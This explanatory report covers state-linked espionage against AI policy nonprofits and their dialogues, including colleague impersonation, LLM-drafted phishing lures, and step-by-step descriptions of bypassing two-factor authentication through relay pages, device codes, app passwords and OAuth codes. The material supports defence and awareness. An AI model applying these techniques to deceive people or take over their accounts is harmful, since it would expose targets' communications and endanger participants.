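# State-linked espionage and influence operations against AI policy nonprofits and the meetings they organise

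## What AI policy nonprofits hold and why states want it

An AI policy nonprofit is a charity, think tank or research institute that tries to influence how governments and companies handle artificial intelligence. Most publish research and brief officials. Some also run convenings, which are private meetings, or series of meetings, that they organise for other people. They choose the participants, book the hotel, circulate the papers and keep the notes. State-linked espionage and influence operations against these nonprofits are covert attempts by a government, its contractors or people working in its interest to read material from these meetings, steer the debate it informs, or punish people who took part. Intelligence services have spied on think tanks and diplomatic meetings for decades. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes a 2026 case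 in which a group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA419 posed as officials, economists and an Anthropic employee in emails to US experts on AI policy.

Diplomats sort international talks into numbered tracks. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) uses "track 1" for official negotiation between governments. In track 1.5, officials meet outside experts but attend in an unofficial capacity, and in track 2 no government takes part. These unofficial talks cannot commit a state to anything, but people hold them because participants can say things that their official counterparts cannot, and because the ideas can reach official negotiations. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, for example, began as track 2 talks. Nonprofits host many such dialogues. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, by the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI),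 describes several that NTI runs, including one between American and Russian experts on cyber threats to nuclear weapons.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West to agree on public statements about extreme risks. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports five meetings so far, the latest in London. The nonprofit that organises them, the Safe AI Forum, became independent of its host organisation, FAR.AI, only in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

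### What is in the files

A convener's most obvious secret is the list of participants. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, suggests considering whether to keep some or all names from the public, because outsiders may think that American and Chinese participants are improperly engaging with an adversary, which can damage their careers. A footnote adds that organisers could not hide the names from governments and should not want to. A foreign intelligence service therefore probably gains less from the names than from the records kept with them, such as private email addresses, phone numbers, passport details, and notes on who recommended whom and who declined. It can use these to decide whom to approach and whom to impersonate.

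An intelligence service can use travel plans to learn when and where a person will be away from the office network. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) reports that, since early May 2026, a Russian group has been redirecting the internet traffic of guests who sign in to hotel Wi-Fi. The security firm ReliaQuest has seen the same activity at conference centres. A booking confirmation also shows the hours when a laptop is likely to be in an empty room.

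Notes of what people said may be especially valuable to a government preparing for talks. Many dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. USIP's experts say that officials in track 1.5 meetings go beyond their talking points and try out "trial balloon" ideas because they do not fear publication. If a facilitator's notes have initials beside each remark, whoever reads them learns who said what, including which adviser doubts the official line, and which concession the other side has already discussed among themselves.

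Current diplomacy makes such notes more useful. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Former officials quoted by Chow in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) argue that such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. By the same reasoning, they give Beijing insight into Washington's, and an intelligence service that steals the notes gains this insight without revealing anything in return. Old notes keep some value too. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. A mailbox covering a period that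 long would show how each side's position changed.

A draft statement is valuable to a government only before publication, while the government can still act on it. Participants in the London IDAIS meeting wrote and signed their statement within three days. At the 2024 Venice meeting, the scientists spent the first half on the statement and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Zhang said at the meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the series' statements as a reference for their own policies. A government that reads such a draft on the first evening can press its own nationals to have a sentence removed, or have a reply ready when the statement is published. It may not need a hacker to get the draft. Guest and colleagues expect participants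 from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than American ones, though they do not think organisers should exclude anyone on that ground.

Correspondence with funders shows who pays for what and what a funder's real messages look like. Attackers can imitate those messages. SecurityWeek's *Western, Russian Civil Society Targeted in Sophisticated Phishing Attacks* describes campaigns against Russian, Belarusian and Western groups in which attackers often posed as colleagues, funders or US government employees. Attackers can also publish the correspondence to discredit a group. The Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, seem to have lost credibility in the United States because so much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered biased towards communism. That damage involved no stolen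 documents, but a private grant letter, quoted selectively, could do the same to an AI dialogue.

A nonprofit's contacts alone can make it worth attacking. A small office may correspond with civil servants, ministers' advisers and safety staff at AI companies, all of whom are much better defended than it is. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, explains in *Tall Tales* (2026) that intruders use a stolen inbox to read up on subjects of strategic interest, write to others as the account's owner, and identify that person's collaborators. Citizen Lab judged that the attackers in the Russian campaigns may have chosen targets for their extensive networks, which included people at high risk inside Russia.

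### Espionage, influence and repression

Most of the uses above are espionage, in which a government only wants information and has every reason to keep quiet after getting it. In an influence operation, a state tries to shape opinion or decisions while hiding its role, for example by leaking or forging letters or by paying an expert to argue its case. Repression targets people, and Citizen Lab describes transnational repression as an effort to extend a government's domestic political controls beyond its borders. Its examples from China include threats against activists' families and physical attacks on protesters. Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong democracy activist in exile in Britain, received at least 13 phishing emails in one month. Hong Kong police had already put her on a bounty list, and she also faced a sexualised harassment campaign that used fake images. The Chinese government rejects the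 term "transnational repression" and describes its pursuit of opponents abroad as legitimate law enforcement.

The people in *Tall Tales* are activists and journalists, and their experience does not transfer directly to computer scientists at a conference. It is still relevant to AI dialogues because some participants, or their parents, live under the government in question. For them, exposure of a candid remark could have worse consequences than embarrassment. A victim usually cannot tell from the first deceptive email which purpose it serves, because one stolen mailbox can be used for all of them.

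Criminals also break into nonprofits, mostly for money. The US Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) lists 44 campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024 that the US government attributed to states, and 33 attacks that it attributed to criminals. Companies and private clients hire hackers as well. In 2020 Citizen Lab exposed Dark Basin, a hack-for-hire group that had targeted American climate nonprofits for a client the researchers could not identify. Domestic opponents may want the same donor letters for a hearing or a newspaper story, and can sometimes get them by subpoena.

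In practice these categories overlap, most of all in China, where private contractors do part of the state's hacking. Leaked files from one contractor, I-Soon, list data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000 and access to a Vietnamese traffic police website at $15,000. US prosecutors alleged in March 2025 that some Chinese hackers had broken into systems on their own initiative and then sold the data to the government. An intrusion of this kind begins as crime and becomes espionage when the state buys the data. At these prices, an intelligence service can afford to target small organisations as well as ministries.

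### How investigators decide who was behind an attack

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes between identifying the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Technical traces help most in identifying the machine. Lin argues that naming the responsible party is also largely a legal and political matter.

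Investigators usually begin with the techniques and malware, then look for the servers and web domains that the attackers used. They ask who would want this particular victim, compare their findings with what companies and governments have already published, and test rival explanations. At the end they say how sure they are. The Congressional Research Service gives the meaning of the usual terms:

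- High confidence: investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the named party did it, and see no viable alternative.
- Moderate confidence: the evidence is clear and convincing, but other explanations remain possible.
- Low confidence: the evidence points to a particular actor, with significant gaps.

Citizen Lab concludes with high confidence that two phishing groups, which it calls GLITTER CARP and SEQUIN CARP, are affiliated with the Chinese government. It cites their choice of targets, simplified Chinese text on a website and accounts that the attackers ran, SEQUIN CARP's use of a Chinese notification service, and earlier findings by three security companies. It also concludes, with medium confidence, that hired contractors may have done the work, because GLITTER CARP's infrastructure had been used against targets as unrelated as Uyghur activists and Taiwan's semiconductor industry,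 and because SEQUIN CARP kept repeating one technique after it had failed, which suggested a tight budget.

The contractor theory is the weaker of these claims, since an overstretched state unit might leave similar traces. Language and choice of services are also weak evidence on their own. TrendAI, a security company, warns that attackers plant false flags and reuse shared infrastructure. The pattern of victims is harder to fake. GLITTER CARP used more than a hundred domains against dozens of people over nine months, and few governments other than China's would have much reason to read the mail of all of them.

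One group can have many names because each company sees a different part of its activity, sorts what it sees into clusters and names them itself. *China-linked APT41 targets government, think tanks, and academics* (Paganini, 2025) lists sixteen other names for the Chinese group APT41, including TA415, Brass Typhoon and Wicked Panda. The US and British governments attribute another group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Many researchers call this group APT29, while Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard and Google calls it ICE RELIC. A new cluster gets a provisional name until someone can connect it to a known group. Microsoft calls the cluster behind the hotel attacks Storm-2945 (UNC7005 to Google) and considers it part of Midnight Blizzard because its techniques, method of extracting email and choice of victims resemble that group's earlier work. Attributing the hotel attacks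 to the SVR therefore depends on both Microsoft's comparison and the two governments' earlier attribution of Midnight Blizzard to the SVR.

Different researchers' names for hacking groups do not always match exactly. Proofpoint's UNK_SparkyCarp used the same infrastructure as GLITTER CARP, but Citizen Lab found no overlap between their victims and treats the two as related activity that may not be identical.

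"Aligned" often means that the attackers go after what a certain government would want. Proofpoint calls TA419 "China-aligned", and Otto points out that Proofpoint's findings do not directly link the activity to the Chinese government. SecurityWeek reports that Coldriver is believed to work under the FSB, Russia's security service, whereas a second group, Coldwastrel, only appears to choose targets in line with Russian interests. "Linked" is vaguer still, and the headline on Otto's article uses it for the group that the text calls aligned. The terms are not used consistently, and Citizen Lab describes the two groups it reports on as aligned with China but also concludes that they are affiliated with the government. The stated confidence and the reasons for it are a better guide to a group's government ties than the adjective.

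Security companies produce most of the public evidence, and they have a commercial motive to publicise threats, particularly those their products detect. Proofpoint, which published its findings on TA419 in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), sells email filtering and protection against account takeover. But the companies usually publish technical details that competitors can check, and Citizen Lab, which sells no such products, confirmed parts of Proofpoint's earlier work. The larger problem for small nonprofits may be that attacks on them go unseen, since an organisation that buys none of these products can have its mailbox taken over without appearing in any company's data.

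Governments can draw on intercepted communications that companies lack. The Congressional Research Service considers government attributions more authoritative than those of companies, and a court's finding of guilt the most authoritative of all. But governments often explain their attributions less than companies do. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, found that only some official attributions mention evidence and few state a level of confidence.

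The public record is also skewed towards certain culprits. The Congressional Research Service counts only attacks on American targets, and several of the companies that publish the most about such attacks are American. Western states spy on meetings too, as British intelligence did at the 2009 G20 summit in London. China, which denies conducting cyber espionage, accuses the United States of operations against Chinese interests. An organiser who promises confidentiality to Chinese and American participants therefore has to consider spying by Western services as well as by Chinese and Russian ones.

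## Impersonating colleagues to start a conversation

People who work on AI policy get many emails from strangers asking for comments on a draft, a speaker for a panel or half an hour on the phone. Researchers in a young field often meet each other by agreeing to such requests. Several state-linked groups exploit this habit through spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to a particular person to obtain access or information. In the 2026 attempts on AI policy experts, the first message was a polite request with nothing harmful in it, and the attackers sent their link only after the recipient replied.

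### How the approach works

The attackers first use public material to choose a target. A think tank's staff page gives a person's name, specialism and often email address, and their publications show what they would be pleased to discuss. Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, which covers a handful of campaigns, including one against American AI specialists in 2024, notes that almost all the recipients' addresses appeared to be public.

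Next they pose as someone else, usually a real person whose name the target will recognise. The simplest way is to open a free email account in that name. In June 2025, according to Proofpoint's *Crossed wires*, attackers posed as Suzanne Maloney, who directs the foreign policy programme at the Brookings Institution, using a Gmail address that spelled her first name "Suzzane". Another method is to put an official-looking domain before the @ sign. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* lists an address with "mail.house.gov" there and a free mail provider after it, so that a hurried reader would think of the US House of Representatives. TA419 also registered web domains one or two letters away from real ones, such as heritiage.org for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

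Proofpoint's *From Social Engineering to DMARC Abuse* describes how Kimsuky, a North Korean group, poses as staff of think tanks and NGOs, partly by abusing weak DMARC settings. A domain's owner publishes a DMARC policy to tell other mail servers what to do with messages that fail an authenticity check. If the policy is lax, servers may deliver a forgery that appears to come from the organisation's real address. A small nonprofit may therefore first learn of an operation when one of its contacts asks about an email that nobody there sent.

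The attacker then sends a harmless message asking for the sort of favour that policy experts do for each other every week. Mail filters look mainly at links, attachments and the sender's reputation, so they are unlikely to flag a few paragraphs of text from an ordinary Gmail account. The recipient has little reason for suspicion either, since most security advice is to distrust unexpected links, attachments and requests for passwords, and the email has none of these.

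By replying, the target confirms that the address works and that the subject interests them. The attackers can then show their false sign-in page only to people who are already talking to them, which probably hides it from security companies for longer. A link that would have seemed odd from a stranger now comes from someone the target has agreed to help, in a thread the target has joined, and appears to lead to documents the target is expecting.

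Some attackers pretend to be cautious. The attacker posing as Maloney insisted on verifying the target's identity and email address before collaborating. A real scholar worried about phishing might do the same, so the request probably made the impersonation more believable.

### TA419 and the experts on AI policy

TA419 has been phishing staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Its first known approach on AI policy came in February 2026, when it wrote to an analyst at a US think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). The US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was highly controversial at the time, and an analyst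 with views on it would have been glad to hear from someone inside the company.

The group began another attempt on 8 July, writing first as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy specialist. Some emails offered a seat on an "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for help with a report about supply chains and export controls for AI, supposedly for the Senate's foreign relations committee. TA419 had made up both the advisory committee and the report. The pretexts were well chosen because they flattered the recipient and gave the sender a reason to share documents later, such as the committee's terms of reference or a draft of the report.

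Anyone who replied got a shortened link that supposedly led to more information. The link went through several redirects, including a fake loading screen that hid a check for automated visitors, and ended at a fake OneDrive folder of documents. Clicking a document opened a fake Microsoft sign-in window that could capture the victim's session even if the account had two-factor authentication.

The Express Tribune's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story, names Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, as one of the targets. An email from "Parker" invited him to join a new AI policy project. It felt "slightly, nebulously off" to him, and after checking with others in the field he realised the sender was an impostor. The real Parker told Reuters that she knew of two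 people, including Engler, who had received such messages in early July.

A vague feeling and colleagues he could ask were enough for Engler, who did not report a misspelled name or a strange address. Proofpoint similarly advises individuals to treat unsolicited outreach about their subject as a possible first stage of an attack and to confirm it through a separate channel. Word of mouth was also quicker than publication, as Proofpoint's research appeared on 1 October, twelve weeks after the first of the July emails. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) calls that research the first public report on TA419.

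Proofpoint told Reuters that the campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, and declined to name them. The true number may be higher. Nobody has publicly reported a stolen account, but Otto notes that Proofpoint did not say whether any accounts were compromised. Proofpoint attributes the campaign to TA419 because of its tools, its servers and domains, and its choice of targets, which matches the known interests of Chinese intelligence.

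### Four earlier campaigns

Other groups had impersonated people to target experts for years. Reuters described North Korea's use of this tactic in a December 2022 story, which Insurance Journal ran as *North Korean Cyber Spies’ New Tactic* (2022). OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes an attempt to attack the company's employees with SugarGh0st malware.

| Campaign | Borrowed identity | Lure | People approached | Known result | Source |
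|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA415, July and August 2025 | Representative John Moolenaar; the US-China Business Council | Comments on a draft sanctions law; a closed-door briefing | Unknown | Unclear whether anyone installed the malware | Proofpoint; SecurityWeek |
| UNK_SmudgedSerpent, June to August 2025 | Suzanne Maloney of Brookings; Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute | Joint work on Iranian politics and foreign policy | More than 20 at one think tank, then one at a time | No known theft | Proofpoint |
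| SugarGh0st emails, May 2024 | A ChatGPT user | A request for help with error messages | Fewer than 10 | OpenAI's filters kept the emails out of work inboxes | Proofpoint; OpenAI |
| Kimsuky, from 2022 | Jenny Town, director of the North Korea analysis site 38 North | A request for an opinion or an article | Unknown | Much success, according to Microsoft | Insurance Journal; Taipei Times (2022) |

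TA415, the Chinese group also known as APT41, was less patient than TA419. Its first emails typically linked to a password-protected archive on Dropbox or a similar service. The password stops mail scanners from looking inside. A victim who opened the file saw a corrupt PDF while a hidden script set up remote access to the computer through a feature of VS Code, a legitimate Microsoft tool for programmers. The corrupt PDF was the only visible sign of the intrusion, and most people who get a broken document blame the sender's software and move on.

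An email in the name of Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, told recipients that their "insights are essential". SecurityWeek reports that the messages went out in July, days before American and Chinese officials met in Sweden. The committee later issued an advisory about what it called an "ongoing" series of such campaigns, according to The Hacker News (2025). Proofpoint attributes the campaign to TA415 with high confidence, making this the firmest of the four attributions. US indictments describe TA415 as a private contractor in Chengdu. It has done business with I-Soon, another contractor, whose leaked files revealed the prices of stolen government data.

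UNK_SmudgedSerpent sent the same proposal about reform in Iran to more than twenty people at one think tank, including some who worked on unrelated subjects such as global health. This was a mistake, because when that many colleagues receive the same odd invitation, one of them is likely to mention it. Proofpoint later saw the group approach only one person at a time. Proofpoint does not explain the change, but the group may have learned from its first attempt.

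The group also reused its messages. Someone posing as Maloney asked one academic for help with an investigation into Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and a week later someone posing as Clawson sent the same academic exactly the same text. Citizen Lab found that a China-aligned group similarly reused identities, frequently impersonating the same people to several targets. Because of such reuse, a warning from one impersonated expert can protect many others. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, says hackers posed as Chen, a reporter in its network, who reported the impersonation to the Taiwanese authorities.

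Telling a correspondent about one's doubts can be dangerous, because it can help an attacker choose another method. When one target told UNK_SmudgedSerpent that its sign-in page looked suspicious, the attackers removed the password request and offered a set of files instead. One of these installed a commercial program for managing computers remotely. Proofpoint found similarities with three known Iranian groups, so it could not attribute the activity to any one of them with high confidence.

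The SugarGh0st emails carried the malware in the first message, in an attachment called "some problems.zip". They went to the work and personal addresses of a few OpenAI employees. OpenAI says the attempts failed and that its security systems kept the emails from reaching the work accounts. Those systems would not normally protect personal accounts. This gap is wider at a nonprofit that corresponds with its advisers and dialogue participants through whatever addresses they use.

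None of these three campaigns led to a publicly confirmed theft, but the method appears to have worked more often in a campaign in Asia. In March 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos was investigating spear-phishing against Taiwan's academics, think tanks and civil society when it found a wider operation. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that Talos found about 350 compromised machines in eight countries, and that most victims had first received phishing emails and decoy documents. Many of the affected networks belonged to governments, so emails of this kind still get intruders into organisations with more security staff than most nonprofits have. The figure does not show how often the emails worked against think tanks.

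### Asking for the analysis itself

Kimsuky found that it often did not need malware. In 2022 the American foreign affairs analyst Daniel DePetris received an email that appeared to come from Jenny Town, who was also a target, and asked for his views on North Korean security issues. When he contacted Town with follow-up questions, he learned that "there was, in fact, no request that was made", as SC Magazine quotes him.

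The group asked questions that a government would want answered. According to Taipei Times, which carried the Reuters story, these included how China would respond if North Korea tested another nuclear weapon, and whether a "quieter" response to the North's "aggression" would be wise. SoS-VO's *North Korean Group Kimsuky Exploits DMARC and Web Beacons* notes that since 2023 the group has also asked experts about nuclear disarmament, sanctions and policy between the United States and South Korea. James Elliott of Microsoft said that the attackers were having "a ton of success with this very, very simple method". They sometimes offered a fee, such as the $300 promised to DePetris for reviewing a document on North Korea's nuclear programme, but Elliott told Reuters that the hackers had never paid anyone, according to Cyber Daily.

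This defeats most technical defences because there may be no link to block, no strange sign-in to notice and no malware to find. The expert writes the answer and sends it willingly. Kimsuky still hacks, however. The security company SentinelOne saw it ask people to review a draft article on the North Korean nuclear threat, mainly to start a conversation, and the group also steals logins for news services that cover the country.

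How much a state gains from such answers depends on the expert. A weekly columnist may tell an impostor little that is not already in print. The more useful replies come from people who know something they would not publish, such as which officials are wavering on a policy or what a working group will probably recommend. A thoughtful reply to TA419's request for feedback on the military use of Claude could have told the group something about the American debate even if the analyst never clicked on a link. Proofpoint describes the campaign as an attempt to get into accounts, so such information is only a possible second benefit. Parker told Reuters that an attempt to get people in AI policy to reveal their plans would not be surprising.

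### What language models have changed

Clumsy English used to reveal many of these emails as fake. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that attackers can now largely avoid such mistakes, because language models write fluently in the professional tone of almost any organisation. Its best example is APT42, a group that Google attributes to the Iranian government. APT42 gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and asked it to devise a persona or scenario that would get the target to engage. It also used Gemini to look up official email addresses, to research possible business partners to find a credible reason for writing, and to understand phrases in languages that its operators did not speak well.

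Most of this is preparation, which used to take a skilled person hours for each target. Google also describes "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable exchange over several messages before the attackers send anything harmful. That would reduce the work needed for the slowest stage. Google traced one case from preparation to attack. A group it calls UNC6418, whose sponsor it does not know, used Gemini to search for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

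OpenAI and Google have been cautious about how much their models help hackers. The hackers behind the SugarGh0st emails asked ChatGPT which themes would interest government employees and requested variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI judged in 2024 that they got nothing they could not have found in public sources. Google had seen no state-backed group achieve a breakthrough by the end of 2025. Both companies have an interest in playing down the misuse of their products, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they assessed. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) relates that by October 2026 Proofpoint was warning that AI-written messages evade familiar email signals. Proofpoint has an interest too, since it promotes a detection method based on the intent of a message.

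Kimsuky's method already worked with human authors when Elliott described it in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that AI has transformed this kind of attack. Language models probably matter more because they let a state approach more people. A convincing letter about export controls once required an operator who wrote good English and followed the subject, and an intelligence service would have saved such a person for prominent targets. If a model can draft the letter from a staff biography, a junior researcher who handles the invitations for a dialogue becomes worth approaching too. There is little public evidence of this yet in AI policy, where the known campaigns have each reached only a few people.

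Some signs of impersonation remain even when an email is well written. They include a free email account for someone who has an institutional one, a committee that no colleague has heard of, and a signature that gives a different address from the sender's, as in one of the false Clawson emails.

### What the choice of targets suggests

Proofpoint told Reuters that TA419's targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The group wrote to people who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Such experts seldom have model weights or chip designs on their computers, but they often know what officials are considering. TA419 had been gathering intelligence on defence, national security, energy and foreign policy before it turned to AI, so it might well have taken up AI policy simply because AI had become part of foreign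 policy.

TA419 mostly chose people who could explain what Washington might do about AI, whereas the SugarGh0st campaign chose targets that would suit someone who wanted the technology itself. The SugarGh0st recipients all had a connection to one leading AI developer, the attackers showed an interest in reaching "technical personnel", and Proofpoint thought they were probably after non-public information about generative AI.

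The inference rests on fewer than ten people, and the topics of the emails add little support, since an attacker writing to an expert on export controls would mention export controls whatever the purpose. An attacker could also use a policy expert's mailbox to reach staff at an AI company, who would probably open a document from a think tank analyst they knew. Proofpoint's use of the word "alone" does not rule this out. Engler, who had seen one of the emails, said he could not speculate about why anyone would want to hack him.

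Timing is even weaker evidence, because a campaign in almost any month of 2025 or 2026 would have coincided with some negotiation or dispute between the United States and China. Proofpoint notes that TA415 began targeting trade experts during trade negotiations between the two countries, and infers that the group wanted to know where economic relations were heading. TA419's emails likewise coincided with disputes over export controls and distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs).

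## Taking over accounts that have two-factor authentication

An impostor who gets a reply from an expert still has to get into the expert's account. Two-factor authentication should make this hard, because a stolen password is not enough without a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code from the owner's phone. In most of the campaigns that Google, Microsoft and Proofpoint have described since 2025, the attackers got around this protection by getting the owner to complete both login steps, then keeping the access that the service granted.

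### An ordinary sign-in

A user signs in with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a text message or an app, a tap on a phone, or a security key. If both are correct, the service sends the browser a session token, which is a string of characters. The browser stores the token and sends it with every later request, so the user does not have to sign in again for each message. The token can stay valid for weeks, and anyone who copies it in that time can use the account from another computer without a password or second factor.

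Services also let a user connect a television, an old mail program, a scheduling tool or a second computer to an account, and they usually check the user's identity only when the user sets up the connection. An attacker who interferes with the setup can read the account for as long as the connection lasts.

Citizen Lab's *Same Sea, New Phish* attributes the spread of these methods to better defences. Users have learned to recognise ordinary phishing, mail services block more of it, and security keys stop some kinds of attack altogether. Citizen Lab cites a Cisco Talos analysis in which nearly half of the incidents Talos had recently handled involved attempts to get around two-factor authentication.

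### False pages that relay the sign-in

An adversary-in-the-middle page is a fake sign-in page that relays what the victim enters to the real service and keeps the resulting session. TA419 used one against the AI policy experts who answered its invitations in July 2026. Its fake OneDrive folder appeared to open a separate Chrome window for the Microsoft sign-in, but Markovic explains that this window was drawn inside the web page. Attackers can put any address in a drawn window's address bar, which may reassure someone who has learned to check the address before typing a password. Unlike a real window, a drawn one cannot move beyond the edge of the browser.

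When the victim entered a password on the false page, the attackers' server immediately passed it to Microsoft. Microsoft asked for the second factor, the false page showed that request to the victim, and the server relayed the victim's code to Microsoft while it was still valid. Otto notes that the victim is dealing with genuine Microsoft systems for part of this process, so the sign-in behaves as it normally would. Microsoft then issued the session token to the attackers' server, because that was the computer that had completed the sign-in.

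TA419 had added its own script to the open-source kit behind the page. The script showed the attackers how far each victim had got and submitted one-time codes the moment they were accepted. It also selected "Keep me signed in" for the victim, which, according to Mascellino, makes the stolen session last longer. A one-time code doesn't protect the victim here because it proves only that the person typing it has the right phone, whatever website they are using. A passkey, by contrast, works only on the genuine site.

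Russian hackers were using the same weakness before TA419's first known campaign. In 2024 Citizen Lab and the digital rights group Access Now described a campaign they called River of Phish and attributed it to Coldriver, a group believed to work for Russia's FSB. The attackers wrote as someone the target knew and attached a PDF that looked encrypted. A link in the PDF, supposedly for decrypting it, led to a fake sign-in page for the target's mail service. If the target entered a password and a one-time code, the attackers used both to sign in and obtain a session token. The locked file gave the attackers a reason to ask for a sign-in, and it would not surprise an expert who expected a confidential draft from a colleague.

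### Codes for somebody else's device

Device code phishing exploits a way of signing in to Microsoft accounts on devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions and meeting-room screens. The user reads a short code from the device's screen, types it into a Microsoft page on a phone or laptop, and signs in there as usual. Microsoft then gives the device access to the account. In the phishing version, attackers start this process on their own device and persuade the victim to enter the code. The victim then "authenticates the threat actor's session rather than their own," as Microsoft (2026) writes in its account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks.

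The victim signs in on Microsoft's real page, at the correct address, so the password and one-time code go only to Microsoft. The attackers never learn them and don't need to. A password manager would not give a warning either, because the site is the right one.

The attackers need to give the victim a reason to type in a code. Microsoft (2025) describes how a group it calls Storm-2372 posed as a prominent person on the messaging app Signal, built rapport, and then sent invitations to online meetings. The invitations imitated those from Microsoft Teams and presented the code as the meeting ID. People used to typing meeting IDs into a web page to join calls would probably do so again without much thought. Microsoft now considers Storm-2372 part of APT29, the group linked to Russia's SVR, and dates APT29's use of device codes to August 2024.

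A code entered on this page should come from a screen in front of the user. If it arrives by email, chat or meeting invitation, it is for somebody else's device.

### App passwords and the case of Keir Giles

Some older mail programs cannot prompt for a second factor. For these, Google and other services let users create an app password, a separate password that opens the account without a second factor. Google's is a random 16-character code that the user generates on a genuine Google settings page and labels with a program's name. *What's in an ASP?* (Roncone and Shields, 2025) describes how a group that Google calls UNC6293 persuaded academics and critics of Russia to create app passwords and hand them over. The campaign ran from at least April to early June 2025.

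One target was Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military and Russian influence operations and a senior associate at Chatham House. He asked Citizen Lab for help afterwards and let it publish what had happened.

On 22 May 2025 Giles received an email from someone claiming to be Claudie S. Weber of the US State Department, inviting him to a consultation. He often received such invitations. The sender used a Gmail account but copied in four addresses ending in state.gov, including one for Weber. Citizen Lab found no evidence that Weber exists and believes the attackers invented the addresses. The State Department's mail server apparently accepts messages to any address, real or not, so Giles would have got no error message when he replied to all of them. He could reasonably assume that one of the other officials would object if the invitation was false.

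The message arrived during working hours in Washington. Its English was fluent but somewhat generic, and the researchers suspect a language model may have helped write it. Giles calls such details "pillars of plausibility".

Giles replied that he was interested but might not be free on the date. The impostor did not press him, but suggested the next day that he join the department's "MS DoS Guest Tenant" platform to be ready for future meetings. The impostor then sent a PDF of instructions, which had official-looking markings and a revision history and contained no malware for a scanner to find. The instructions were to create an app password on his Google account, name it "ms.state.gov", and send it to the official who had invited him. Google accepts any text as the name, but this one made the procedure look like adding a State Department application.

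Giles had trouble with some accounts, and the first one on which he got the procedure to work was presumably not one the attackers wanted. The impostor then said an "IT Team" needed screenshots of two settings pages from both his work and personal accounts, so Giles was in effect helping the attackers troubleshoot. Over several weeks and more than ten exchanges, he created app passwords on multiple accounts and sent them to the impostor.

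Google eventually spotted the attack, locked the affected accounts and disabled the attackers' address. When Giles recovered his accounts, he found a record of a suspicious login attempt on 4 June. He suspects that the attackers will publish altered versions of what they took, and Citizen Lab considers this likely.

Google sends an alert to the mailbox, the recovery address and any signed-in device when someone creates an app password. This helps if a stranger created it, but Giles created his own, so an alert would only have confirmed that he had followed the instructions. He studies Russian deception for a living, and Citizen Lab thinks even a vigilant user was unlikely to notice anything out of place. Training staff to look for odd details in emails would therefore probably not have prevented this attack. The best clue was the request itself, since no meeting platform needs a password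 to a guest's mailbox.

Google found a second campaign with a Ukrainian theme and connected it to the first because the attackers had signed in to accounts from the same IP address in both. The group continued despite the publicity. By late June it had opened new accounts with names similar to the old ones and was again writing to people who had answered before, still posing as State Department staff. It also began sending calendar invitations with links to Zoom and Google Meet, plus a link to a Microsoft sign-in page for an application the attackers controlled.

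### Permissions and "verification codes"

OAuth is a standard that lets users authorise one application to use their account with another service. A scheduling tool, for example, can use it to read someone's Google calendar without learning their Google password. The user signs in on Google's page and agrees to the request. Google then sends the browser back to the tool with a code in the web address, which the tool exchanges for an access token.

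By June 2026 UNC6293 was asking targets to sign in to a genuine service and then send back either the full web address they had landed on or a "verification code", according to The Hacker News' *Suspected Russian Hackers Abuse Google OAuth and WhatsApp Linking to Hijack Accounts* (2026). The name was well chosen, because people associate verification codes with proving who they are, but this code gave the attackers access to the account. Few people know that a web address can contain such a code, so someone who would never send a stranger a password might well send an address that seems to have led nowhere.

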